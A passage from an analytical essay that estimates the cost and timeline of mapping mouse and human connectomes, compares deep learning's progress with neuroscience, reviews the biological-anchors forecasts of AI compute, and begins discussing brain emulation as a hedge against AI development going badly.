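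5 × 10^17 / (20 × 2 × 10^8) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4 years

Imaging is therefore slow but manageable, and proofreading is the main obstacle. Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. The fly map took 33 person-years, shared among 287 researchers and volunteers from the public, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly but would need 3,000 times the labour, because its neurons are larger and branch in more complicated ways.

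Even 100,000 person-years may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the local branches of one pyramidal neuron takes about 40 hours. The mouse's neocortex has about 8.6 million neurons, and if each took that long, proofreading the neocortex alone would take about 170,000 person-years. Most of the mouse's other neurons are in the cerebellum and are much simpler.

Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds about $800 million for the software that aligns the images and traces the neurons. He estimates that proofreading makes up more than 95 percent of the total cost, though his figures imply 86 to 95 percent. Cheaper microscopes would still do little to reduce the total unless proofreading also became much cheaper.

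### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a light microscope. *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues* describes the basic procedure. Researchers fix the tissue, attach its proteins to a water-absorbing gel and use an enzyme or other chemicals to loosen the tissue so that it stretches evenly. When they add water, the gel swells four or five times in every direction and carries the proteins with it. The gain in detail is simple to calculate:

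effective resolution = the microscope's resolution / the expansion factor

A microscope that normally distinguishes features about 300 nanometres apart can then distinguish features about 70 nanometres apart. That is still too coarse for the thinnest axons, but researchers can swell the tissue more than once. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a method that expands mouse cortex about 16-fold. It resolves details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth, which is enough to trace all the neurons in a sample.

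However, expansion does not reduce the number of voxels. A mouse brain expanded 16-fold in every direction would fill about two litres. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre with LICONN took 6.5 hours on an ordinary light microscope. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one of the 91-beam electron microscopes.

ExA-SPIM, a faster light microscope, has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour. It costs at most $250,000, while a multi-beam electron microscope costs $7 million or more. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) gives rough figures of 10^11 voxels per dollar for ExA-SPIM and 10^9 for multi-beam electron microscopes. At those rates, recording 5 × 10^17 voxels would cost about $5 million with ExA-SPIM and $500 million with electron microscopes.

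But ExA-SPIM's whole-brain images were far too coarse for a connectome. With fourfold expansion, the system's effective resolution is about 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth. Researchers used it to follow the long axons of a small number of labelled neurons, not to find every synapse. The $5 million figure assumes that the system can keep its speed on tissue expanded much further, and it covers imaging in only one colour.

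### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation that Payne works for, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Neighbouring axons look much the same in a grey image, so software easily jumps from one to another. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe how they label each neuron with a random combination of proteins:

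1. They inject a mixture of viruses into a living mouse's brain. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 different proteins.
2. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the viruses and fills itself with the corresponding proteins.
3. After the mouse's death, they expand slices of the brain fivefold and stain them in seven rounds with antibodies that show which proteins are present.
4. Software treats the combination as a barcode. It separates touching branches with different barcodes and joins broken pieces that have the same one.

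Eighteen proteins allow 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 combinations. In the first test, on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of the hippocampus, 80 percent of the cells had a unique barcode. Software could follow labelled neurons about eight times as far before making an error. It could also reconnect a neuron across a gap in the images, which matters because a lost slice cuts every axon that passes through it.

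A mouse has about 270 neurons for every possible 18-protein barcode, so many neurons would share one, but software is unlikely to confuse neurons on opposite sides of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, only about 0.02 percent of the neurons in a human brain would share both a barcode and a synaptic connection. Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder, because the viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron, and one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

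In December 2024 Payne predicted an entire mouse connectome within five years, assuming that the imaged volume and the variety of barcodes would each grow about tenfold a year. Going from 0.01 to 500 cubic millimetres is a 50,000-fold increase, which would take 4.7 years at that rate, so the forecast is at least consistent. But it leaves almost no room for delay, and tenfold growth gets harder as each step requires more microscopes, staining and computing.

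### What PATHFINDER's speed measures

The third advance behind the lower cost estimates is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025. It proposes many ways of joining fragments of neurons, then uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions to score how plausible each resulting shape is for a neuron. It works on electron microscope images and does not need barcodes.

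Schons writes in his essay for Asimov Press that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). This is probably how much a person can proofread in an hour with the program's help, not the program's running speed. PATHFINDER's makers reported that it made proofreading up to 84 times as productive, and 67,200 is exactly 84 times 800, which is probably a person's hourly rate without it.

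A mouse brain contains 5 × 10^11 cubic microns, so:

5 × 10^11 / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

If the hours are computing time, this is a small problem, since 170 computers could finish in five years. If they are human labor, the work would take about 3,700 person-years, or 740 people working full time for five years. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the labor would cost about $74 million. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, or $260 million to $780 million in total.

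PATHFINDER's improvement over Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years is also smaller than 84-fold, at about 27-fold. The 84-fold figure is relative to a rate of 800 cubic microns an hour, at which a mouse brain would take more than 300,000 person-years, three times what Wellcome expected. A 27-fold improvement would still save an enormous amount of work if it holds for an entire brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the result came from high-quality images and that other researchers need to confirm it on different data.

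Schons's estimate of $100 million and five years therefore looks optimistic. Later in the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions", assuming that proofreading is almost completely automated, and that later ones would cost tens of millions. Storage alone could exceed even the higher figure, because Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Compression could solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a program that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, which would reduce 500 petabytes to about four.

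### What has worked on a whole brain

The methods have worked separately, mostly on tiny samples. X-ray microscopes are another option. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so the tissue needs fewer slices, but these microscopes have not yet combined speed with enough detail.

| Method | Largest mouse sample | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy (MICrONS) | 1 cubic millimetre | Synapses |
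| Fast expansion microscopy (ExA-SPIM) | Whole brain | Long axons of a few labelled neurons |
| Detailed expansion microscopy (LICONN) | 0.001 cubic millimetres | Synapses |
| Protein barcodes (PRISM) | 0.01 cubic millimetres | Synapses of labelled neurons |
| X-ray microscopy | Whole brain | Cells, but synapses only in small samples |

Automated proofreading has helped map the complete nervous system of a male fly. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that ranks possible corrections so that people can make 90 percent of the useful joins with 20 percent of the effort. Its developers also ran it on a million loose fragments from the fly map and accepted 200,000 joins without human review, which raised the share of complete connections by only 1.3 percentage points.

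The next step for electron microscopy is to map about ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme that includes two projects of this size, led by Harvard and the Allen Institute. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected Harvard's funding, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work appeared to be continuing. Each project covers only 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain, but success would test the cost estimates.

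### A zettabyte of images

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, roughly 2,400 times a mouse's. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop settled on voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which gives:

1.2 × 10^24 cubic nanometres / 1,250 ≈ 10^21 voxels

At one byte per voxel, that is a zettabyte, or a million petabytes. Google Research also estimates up to a zettabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming slightly smaller voxels and two bytes for each. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025.

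In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest map of human brain tissue detailed enough to show individual synapses. It covers about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain imaged at the same density would need about 1.6 zettabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the sample. Experts had proofread only 104 of the cells in the original release, spending more than 3.5 hours on each.

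The finished map would be far smaller than the images. Suppose a brain has 164 trillion synapses, an estimate for the neocortex alone. A computer needs 37 bits to give each of 86 billion neurons its own number, so recording which two neurons a synapse joins takes 74 bits. Another 22 bits could hold its strength and type, which makes 12 bytes in all:

164 × 10^12 × 12 bytes ≈ 2 petabytes

That is about one five-hundred-thousandth of a zettabyte and would fit easily in a data centre. Estimates for the entire brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so the total could be several times larger but still manageable. The list leaves out the neurons' shapes and most of their chemistry.

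If software could trace neurons as the images arrived, researchers could delete most of the raw data. The first human map will probably need more storage than that, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation requires and researchers will want to re-examine the images. Compressing a zettabyte of images 128-fold would leave about 8,000 petabytes, or 8 petabytes at each of a thousand sites. The largest technology companies could probably store that. Zanichelli and colleagues also calculate that imaging a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits of data a second before compression, which is within the capacity of the internal networks in Google's data centres.

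Microscopes and labour would be harder to find. At 200 million voxels a second, one electron microscope would take about 190,000 years to record 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. Ten thousand would take 19 years and cost $70 billion to $100 billion to buy. Even at PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million person-years. A human connectome therefore depends on software that needs almost no human correction, whereas a mouse connectome might be possible without such software.

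Schons gets a similar total, about $100 billion for the first human map, by multiplying his mouse estimate by a thousand. But he also suggests that the first complete human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, which would require mapping costs to fall a long way first. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years.

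X-rays might shorten the imaging. SYNAPSE, an international collaboration that aims to image a human brain at 300 nanometres, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, one instrument could image a 1.2-litre brain in a little over two years. The images would show cells and long fibres but not synapses. Combining X-rays with expanded tissue could in principle supply the missing detail. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (Collins, 2026) reports the first such images, which show cell bodies but not the branches that connect them. Collins calls mapping the human brain a distant goal.

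### Extrapolating from a worm and a fly

Kurzweil's genome-project analogy suggests ignoring such totals and asking how fast the work is doubling. The complete worm map of 1986 had 302 neurons and the fly map of 2024 had 139,255. The number of doublings between them is:

log₂(139,255 / 302) ≈ 8.8

Over 38 years, that is one doubling every 4.3 years. A mouse brain is about 9 doublings beyond the fly, and a human brain about 19. The dates depend almost entirely on the pace:

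| Time per doubling | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 years (worm to fly) | about 2063 | about 2107 |
| 2 years | about 2042 | about 2062 |
| 1 year | about 2033 | about 2043 |

None of these gives a human brain map by 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, so someone who accepts that date can hardly also believe that such AI needs a complete human connectome.

The historical pace is a poor guide because an exponential curve fits any two points perfectly, and adding a third point changes the doubling time greatly. The hemibrain, a partial fly map from 2020, had about 20,000 largely intact neurons. The doubling time was 5.6 years from the worm to the hemibrain, about 1.4 years from the hemibrain to the full fly brain, and more than seven years from there to the male fly map of 2026, which had 166,700 neurons. These swings reflect which animals researchers chose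 to map and the limited number of neurons in a fly, rather than equally sharp changes in the pace of mapping.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) mentions two other complete maps, one of a fly larva and one of the larva of a marine worm, *Platynereis dumerilii*. Both came long after the first worm map and are smaller than the adult fly's, so including them would make the curve even less regular.

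Counting neurons also understates how far away a human brain is, because microscopes have to image volume. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's but at least 15 million times the volume, which puts it 24 or 25 doublings away instead of 19.

Cost per neuron is a more useful measure, and it gives similarly distant dates at the old pace. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $16,500 for the worm and roughly $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects, so it has halved about every 5.3 years. Proofreading a rodent neuron still costs up to about $1,000. To map a brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to roughly $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. At the old pace, that would take about 35 years for the mouse and 88 for the human. A government willing to spend $100 billion could afford a human map at about a dollar per neuron, which would take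 about 53 years to reach.

A single invention could bring all these dates forward. An 84-fold gain in proofreading equals more than six doublings, or 27 years at the worm-to-fly pace. Problems other than computing could also stall progress. Payne and colleagues point out that nobody has traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three directions, and a mouse brain would require about 500 such blocks. Larger brains are also harder to cut into smooth slabs, and stains take longer to soak through thick tissue.

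How long a project takes also depends on people's choices. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, the worm and fly maps each took more than ten years. The fly team mapped far more neurons in a comparable time because it had better tools and many more people. Better tools will not produce a human map without funding.

### Scanning a living brain

All these methods require a dead brain. Kurzweil hoped that scanners would eventually map living people's brains, but the MRI machine in Stanford's digital-twin project still resolves detail only down to about a millimetre, little better than the scanners of 2005.

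A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and functional MRI combines their activity into one signal. Connectomics requires a resolution of about 10 nanometres, so a scanner with one-millimetre resolution would have to improve 100,000-fold in each direction, or 10^15-fold by volume. That is about 50 doublings, so even at the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2005, scanners would not have reached this resolution until about 2055.

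Recording individual neurons in a living person currently requires electrodes in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe surgical recordings of up to about 100 neurons at once, usually lasting 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and people have used it at home for long periods. But surgeons cannot fill a brain with such threads without damaging it. In mice, microscopes can record about a million neurons at once, but this requires genetic changes and surgery that would be unethical in healthy people.

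Kurzweil's alternative, nanobots in the brain's capillaries, does not exist yet. He expected it this decade, which has only three years left. Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of recording methods covers electrodes, MRI, ultrasound and light, but not nanobots. Engineers would have to make the machines small enough, power them, collect their data and give them a sensor that could detect synapses through the capillary wall.

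Dead brain tissue is easier to study than a working brain because researchers can slice it, enlarge it and spend years photographing it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect mammalian wiring maps to become feasible long before anyone can record the activity of every neuron.

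## Deep learning: AI built without a brain map

While neuroscientists were working out how to map a mouse's brain, AI developers used deep learning to build systems that write software and solve open problems in mathematics. In deep learning, a computer adjusts the connections in a many-layered artificial network to reduce the network's errors. This doesn't require a brain map, but it does take a lot of data and computing power.

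### How the networks learn

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Each layer of neurons takes its inputs from the layer before. If h_k is the list of outputs from layer k, a typical layer computes:

h_k = max(0, W_k · h_(k−1) + b_k)

The weights W_k start as random numbers, and b_k is a list of adjustable offsets. During training, the computer runs the network on examples, measures the error L and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

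w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. Backpropagation finds the slope ∂L/∂w for every weight in one backward pass from the output to the input. Without it, the computer would have to test the weights one at a time, which would be far too slow for a network with billions of them.

A language model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its error is the average of how surprised it is by the true one:

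L = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives values of L, the prediction error, for several models. On OpenAI's own code, the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics when its error was about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model. That seems a small improvement for such a large change in ability, but Sejnowski explains in *Are brains and AI converging?* that a model has to learn how sentences work and what they mean to predict text better.

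Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. This can add a lot of ability without improving the original predictions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step.

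In his account of how OpenAI builds its models, Pachocki mentions large computers, large datasets and training techniques, but no brain data. Even Kurzweil credited algorithms and data in 2024.

### What AI owes to neuroscience

Several of AI's basic ideas came from neuroscience. When McCulloch and Pitts described their artificial neuron in 1943, they needed to know only that a neuron fires when it receives enough input.

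The layered design of artificial vision networks came from recordings of single neurons. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made such recordings in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each cell of the second kind collected signals from several of the first. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of the two kinds. Yann LeCun and his colleagues later used backpropagation to train similar networks, called convolutional networks, to read handwritten digits. These networks reuse the same small set of weights across the image, so they have to learn to detect an edge only once.

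For reward learning, engineers did not even need electrodes. Sejnowski traces temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, to experiments in which animals learned which actions brought rewards. The method keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward to expect in each situation s. After moving to a new situation s′ and receiving a reward r, it corrects the estimate:

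V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the surprise, α is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired much as this surprise term would predict, so an algorithm inspired by behaviour helped to explain recordings from the brain.

None of these ideas required a connectome. The artificial neuron and Fukushima's network came before the roundworm's wiring diagram, which was published in 1986. Richard Sutton published temporal difference learning in 1988, but he drew on theories of animal learning rather than the worm's wiring diagram.

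The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is harder to trace to the brain. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translating text. A transformer feeds each new word it produces back in as input, and Sejnowski compares this to a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help produce sequences of movements. The resemblance may turn out to be informative, but noticing it afterwards does not show that it helped anyone design the transformer.

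Brain mapping, however, depends heavily on AI. The fly and mouse maps were possible because artificial neural networks traced most of the neurons, which would have taken people far too long.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure because it uses real paid work. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare the AI's result with a professional's and count how often the AI's is at least as good.

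When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent in results Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

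Scores on academic questions have risen similarly. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The best score was 8 percent when the exam appeared in January 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. In 30 hours, a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check.

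Kurzweil's idea of human-level intelligence includes physical skill, and AI is improving at that too. In a test with simulated robots, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.4 percent.

During all this, the largest synapse-level map of mouse brain remained one cubic millimetre.

Human-level AI has not clearly arrived. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the freelance projects, so it remains logically possible that the last step needs a brain map. But anyone who claims that human-level AI requires a brain map now has to name an ability that AI cannot acquire without one, and explain how the map would supply it. Reasoning and paid work would have been plausible candidates in 2005, but AI can now do some of both.

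### What people still do better

Efficiency is the best candidate. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, but the gap is still enormous.

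People also learn on very little energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or some 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips that draw up to 700 watts:

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours

That is about 4,000 times as much. But a company can train a model once and copy it for millions of users, whereas every person has to learn separately.

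The other weakness is continual learning. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. If they simply kept training it on new tasks, it would tend to lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. People can learn a new skill, such as driving, without losing an old one, such as swimming.

Neuroscience has already suggested a partial remedy. Experiments on mice indicated that the brain protects some of the synapses that a new skill has strengthened. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, imitated this by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

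L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i · (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of a weight after the old task, F_i estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. This makes important weights hard to change and leaves the others free. The method let one network learn several Atari games in turn, though it did not play them as well as separate networks did. Kirkpatrick's team used a general finding about synapses and did not need a map of them.

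A connectome could matter more if animals learn quickly because they are born with the right wiring. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), arguing that most animal behaviour comes from innate circuits rather than clever learning, and that engineers could look to the brain's wiring for better starting points. If he is right, a map of a newborn mammal's brain might provide something that more text would not. But the useful part would probably be the general pattern of the wiring, and engineers would still have to show that it helps with tasks the animal never faced.

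### Attempts to improve AI with brain data

Recent attempts to use brain data have produced real but narrow gains. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) took speech models already trained on ordinary recordings and trained them further to predict functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. The models then needed only a fifth as much scanning data to predict a new person's brain activity, and their predictions improved by up to 50 percent. The models also did better on tests of meaning, but the two large figures measure how well they predict brain activity, not how well they understand speech.

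The fly offers a more direct test of wiring. Jin and colleagues trained a network with the fly connectome's structure to control a virtual fly and compared it with randomly connected and rewired versions. The network with the real wiring needed less training and performed better. This is encouraging for people who think connectomes can help engineers, but a fly's brain evolved to control a fly's body. Nobody has shown a similar advantage for writing software or answering questions.

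It can also be hard to tell whether a brain-inspired feature is the reason a system works. In 2025 the startup Sapient Intelligence released its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has a slow module and a fast one because brain regions operate at different speeds. With only 27 million adjustable numbers and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in the same setup. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer. Later that year Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the biological rationale, kept the refinement and scored 45 percent with a single network about a quarter of the size.

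AI can also improve without resembling the brain more closely. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, compared more than 600 vision models with data from people and monkeys. Larger models kept becoming more humanlike in how they recognised objects, but their match to the recorded neurons levelled off.

Sejnowski's bolder idea is to train something like a language model on huge recordings of brain activity and natural behaviour. This would test whether a machine can learn anything from such recordings that it cannot learn from text and video, and it would not use a wiring diagram either.

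### The brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computing AI will need and do not expect engineers to copy it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10^13 calculations per second, based on a comparison with the retina that Kurzweil later borrowed. He expected a supercomputer to match that speed by 2010. The Roadrunner supercomputer sustained about 100 times that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

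Joseph Carlsmith did the most careful estimate of this kind in 2020, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the signals that pass between neurons. Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses every second, and he allowed 1 to 100 calculations for each:

10^13 × 1 = 10^13  to  10^15 × 100 = 10^17 calculations per second

Carlsmith checked this against other methods, including one based on the brain's energy use. He concluded that 10^15 calculations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be necessary. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 falls within that range. Carlsmith also noted that a powerful enough computer would still need the right software, which might be very hard to create.

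His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the estimate to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably need to be about as smart as people. Epoch AI notes that Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods, then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

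Her report considers six ways of using biology to estimate the training computation:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The examples last from under an hour to several days | 30% |
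| Long horizon | The examples last from weeks to decades | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have performed | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that all six are too low. For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is roughly:

C = F × H × D

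The total computation is F × H × D, where F is the computation the network performs per second, H is the length of an example in seconds, and D is the number of examples. If F is 10^16 and D is 10^15, one-second examples require 10^31 operations, and examples lasting about twelve days (10^6 seconds) require 10^37. Most of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which has little to do with the brain.

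The lifetime anchor starts at 10^24 operations, which is 10^15 calculations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised her central estimate to about 10^28 because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is around 10^41. Together, the anchors gave a median date of about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation differently, so the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought that new methods would keep changing how much computing AI needs, in ways no one could predict from biology.

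Yudkowsky somewhat reluctantly offered a biological guess of his own. *Bio Anchors* reports his view that Moravec's forecast failed because it left out training. He thought a proper estimate of the training would fall between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and a childhood, in which a well-designed brain uses its data efficiently. Earlier forecasters had usually been too optimistic, but he suspected that Cotra's date was too late.

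Defenders replied that the anchors could be useful without being exact. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, writing on his blog Cold Takes, called the report the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew, with some caveats. He also stressed that, regardless of the finer assumptions, developers would probably build models comparable in size to the brain within a decade or so, and that even some of the extreme amounts of computing could become affordable this century. A forecaster can use the anchors as a loose upper limit on the computation needed, since evolution produced intelligence with a finite amount.

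That reply is fair, but it also concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. An upper limit on how long AI needs to take can't be used to predict how much sooner a better algorithm will arrive.

### Ten to the twenty-sixth

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models were the most capable available. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's figure applies only to "most" models.

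At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 calculations per second, a brain would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 calculations. These models therefore used up to about a hundred times the computation of a 32-year human life, and about a thousand-trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. As Yudkowsky guessed, the amount is between that of a childhood and that of evolution, though it is very close to that of a childhood.

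A direct comparison with Cotra's other figures would be misleading, because hers assume the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms let developers do more with each operation, and the size of the correction depends on how fast they improved:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over six years | What 10^26 operations in 2026 would equal with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (close to Cotra's assumption) | 5 times | 5 × 10^26 |
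| 3 times | 730 times | 7 × 10^28 |
| 6 times | 47,000 times | 5 × 10^30 |

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses the threefold rate and attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her slower rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a rate of about sixfold. At either rate, the Claude models have passed Cotra's central figure for the lifetime anchor. At the sixfold rate, they are approaching the figure for training a brain-sized network on one-second examples.

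Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with more or less predicting the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing. But *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithms, which biology could not help her predict. Her larger anchors could still be right about some future system, since the models of 2026 have not yet transformed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did.

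These forecasts rely on rough totals, such as the number of synapses and how often neurons fire. Even if the brain were a perfect benchmark for AI, forecasters would not need to know which neuron connects to which.

### Aeroplanes and birds

The history of flight supports the comparison between AI and aeroplanes, but the first aeroplane builders did learn from birds. Otto Lilienthal studied storks and measured the lift of curved surfaces like their wings. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist their wingtips to regain balance in a gust, and the Wright brothers built wings that twisted.

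The Wright brothers designed their aircraft by watching whole birds and measuring simple shapes. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than they expected, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. Engineers had also stopped copying the way a bird's wings provide both lift and thrust. In 1799, George Cayley proposed a flying machine with fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust.

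AI has developed in much the same way. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings provided a hint, as the buzzards' wingtips had, and developers found most of the rest by training networks and seeing what worked.

The analogy with flight is weaker as a prediction. The Wrights could tell at once whether a machine was flying and could measure lift with a balance. Intelligence has no comparable measure, so an AI system can look finished and still lack something important. Aeroplanes also fly faster than birds but can't do everything birds can. An engineer who wanted an aircraft to land on a twig would have good reason to study birds again, but would probably start by filming their landings rather than mapping every feather.

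## Proposals to fund brain emulation as a hedge

AI developers have made their progress so far without a brain map, but some scientists and donors still want to spend much more on brain mapping and emulation. They often call this spending a hedge, meaning that it would be useful if AI development went badly, which could happen in two very different ways.

AI could stall if further progress depends on something that brains do and today's systems do not. Partial maps, emulations of small animals and models fitted to recordings might then show developers what is missing. Or AI could keep improving and turn out to be unsafe. Emulated people might then provide a more trustworthy kind of machine intelligence, if they were available before the unsafe AI or soon after it.

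Brain emulation research can succeed as a hedge against stalled AI progress even if nobody ever emulates a person. The usual proposal to use it as a hedge against unsafe AI requires a working human emulation before such AI is built.

### Insurance against AI stalling

Donors and investors have already committed a lot of money to learning from the brain. Astera (2025), a private research institute, promised more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026), its co-founder committed more than $1 billion over the next decade to brain-inspired AI. Astera's reason, given in *Neuro-AI*, is that current models are "jagged", or uneven in their abilities, and far less efficient than a brain.

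The startup Flourish has raised another $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It plans to use electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may be basic processing units of the cortex. It hopes to find AI designs that need less than a tenth of the power, and expects a breakthrough within five years.

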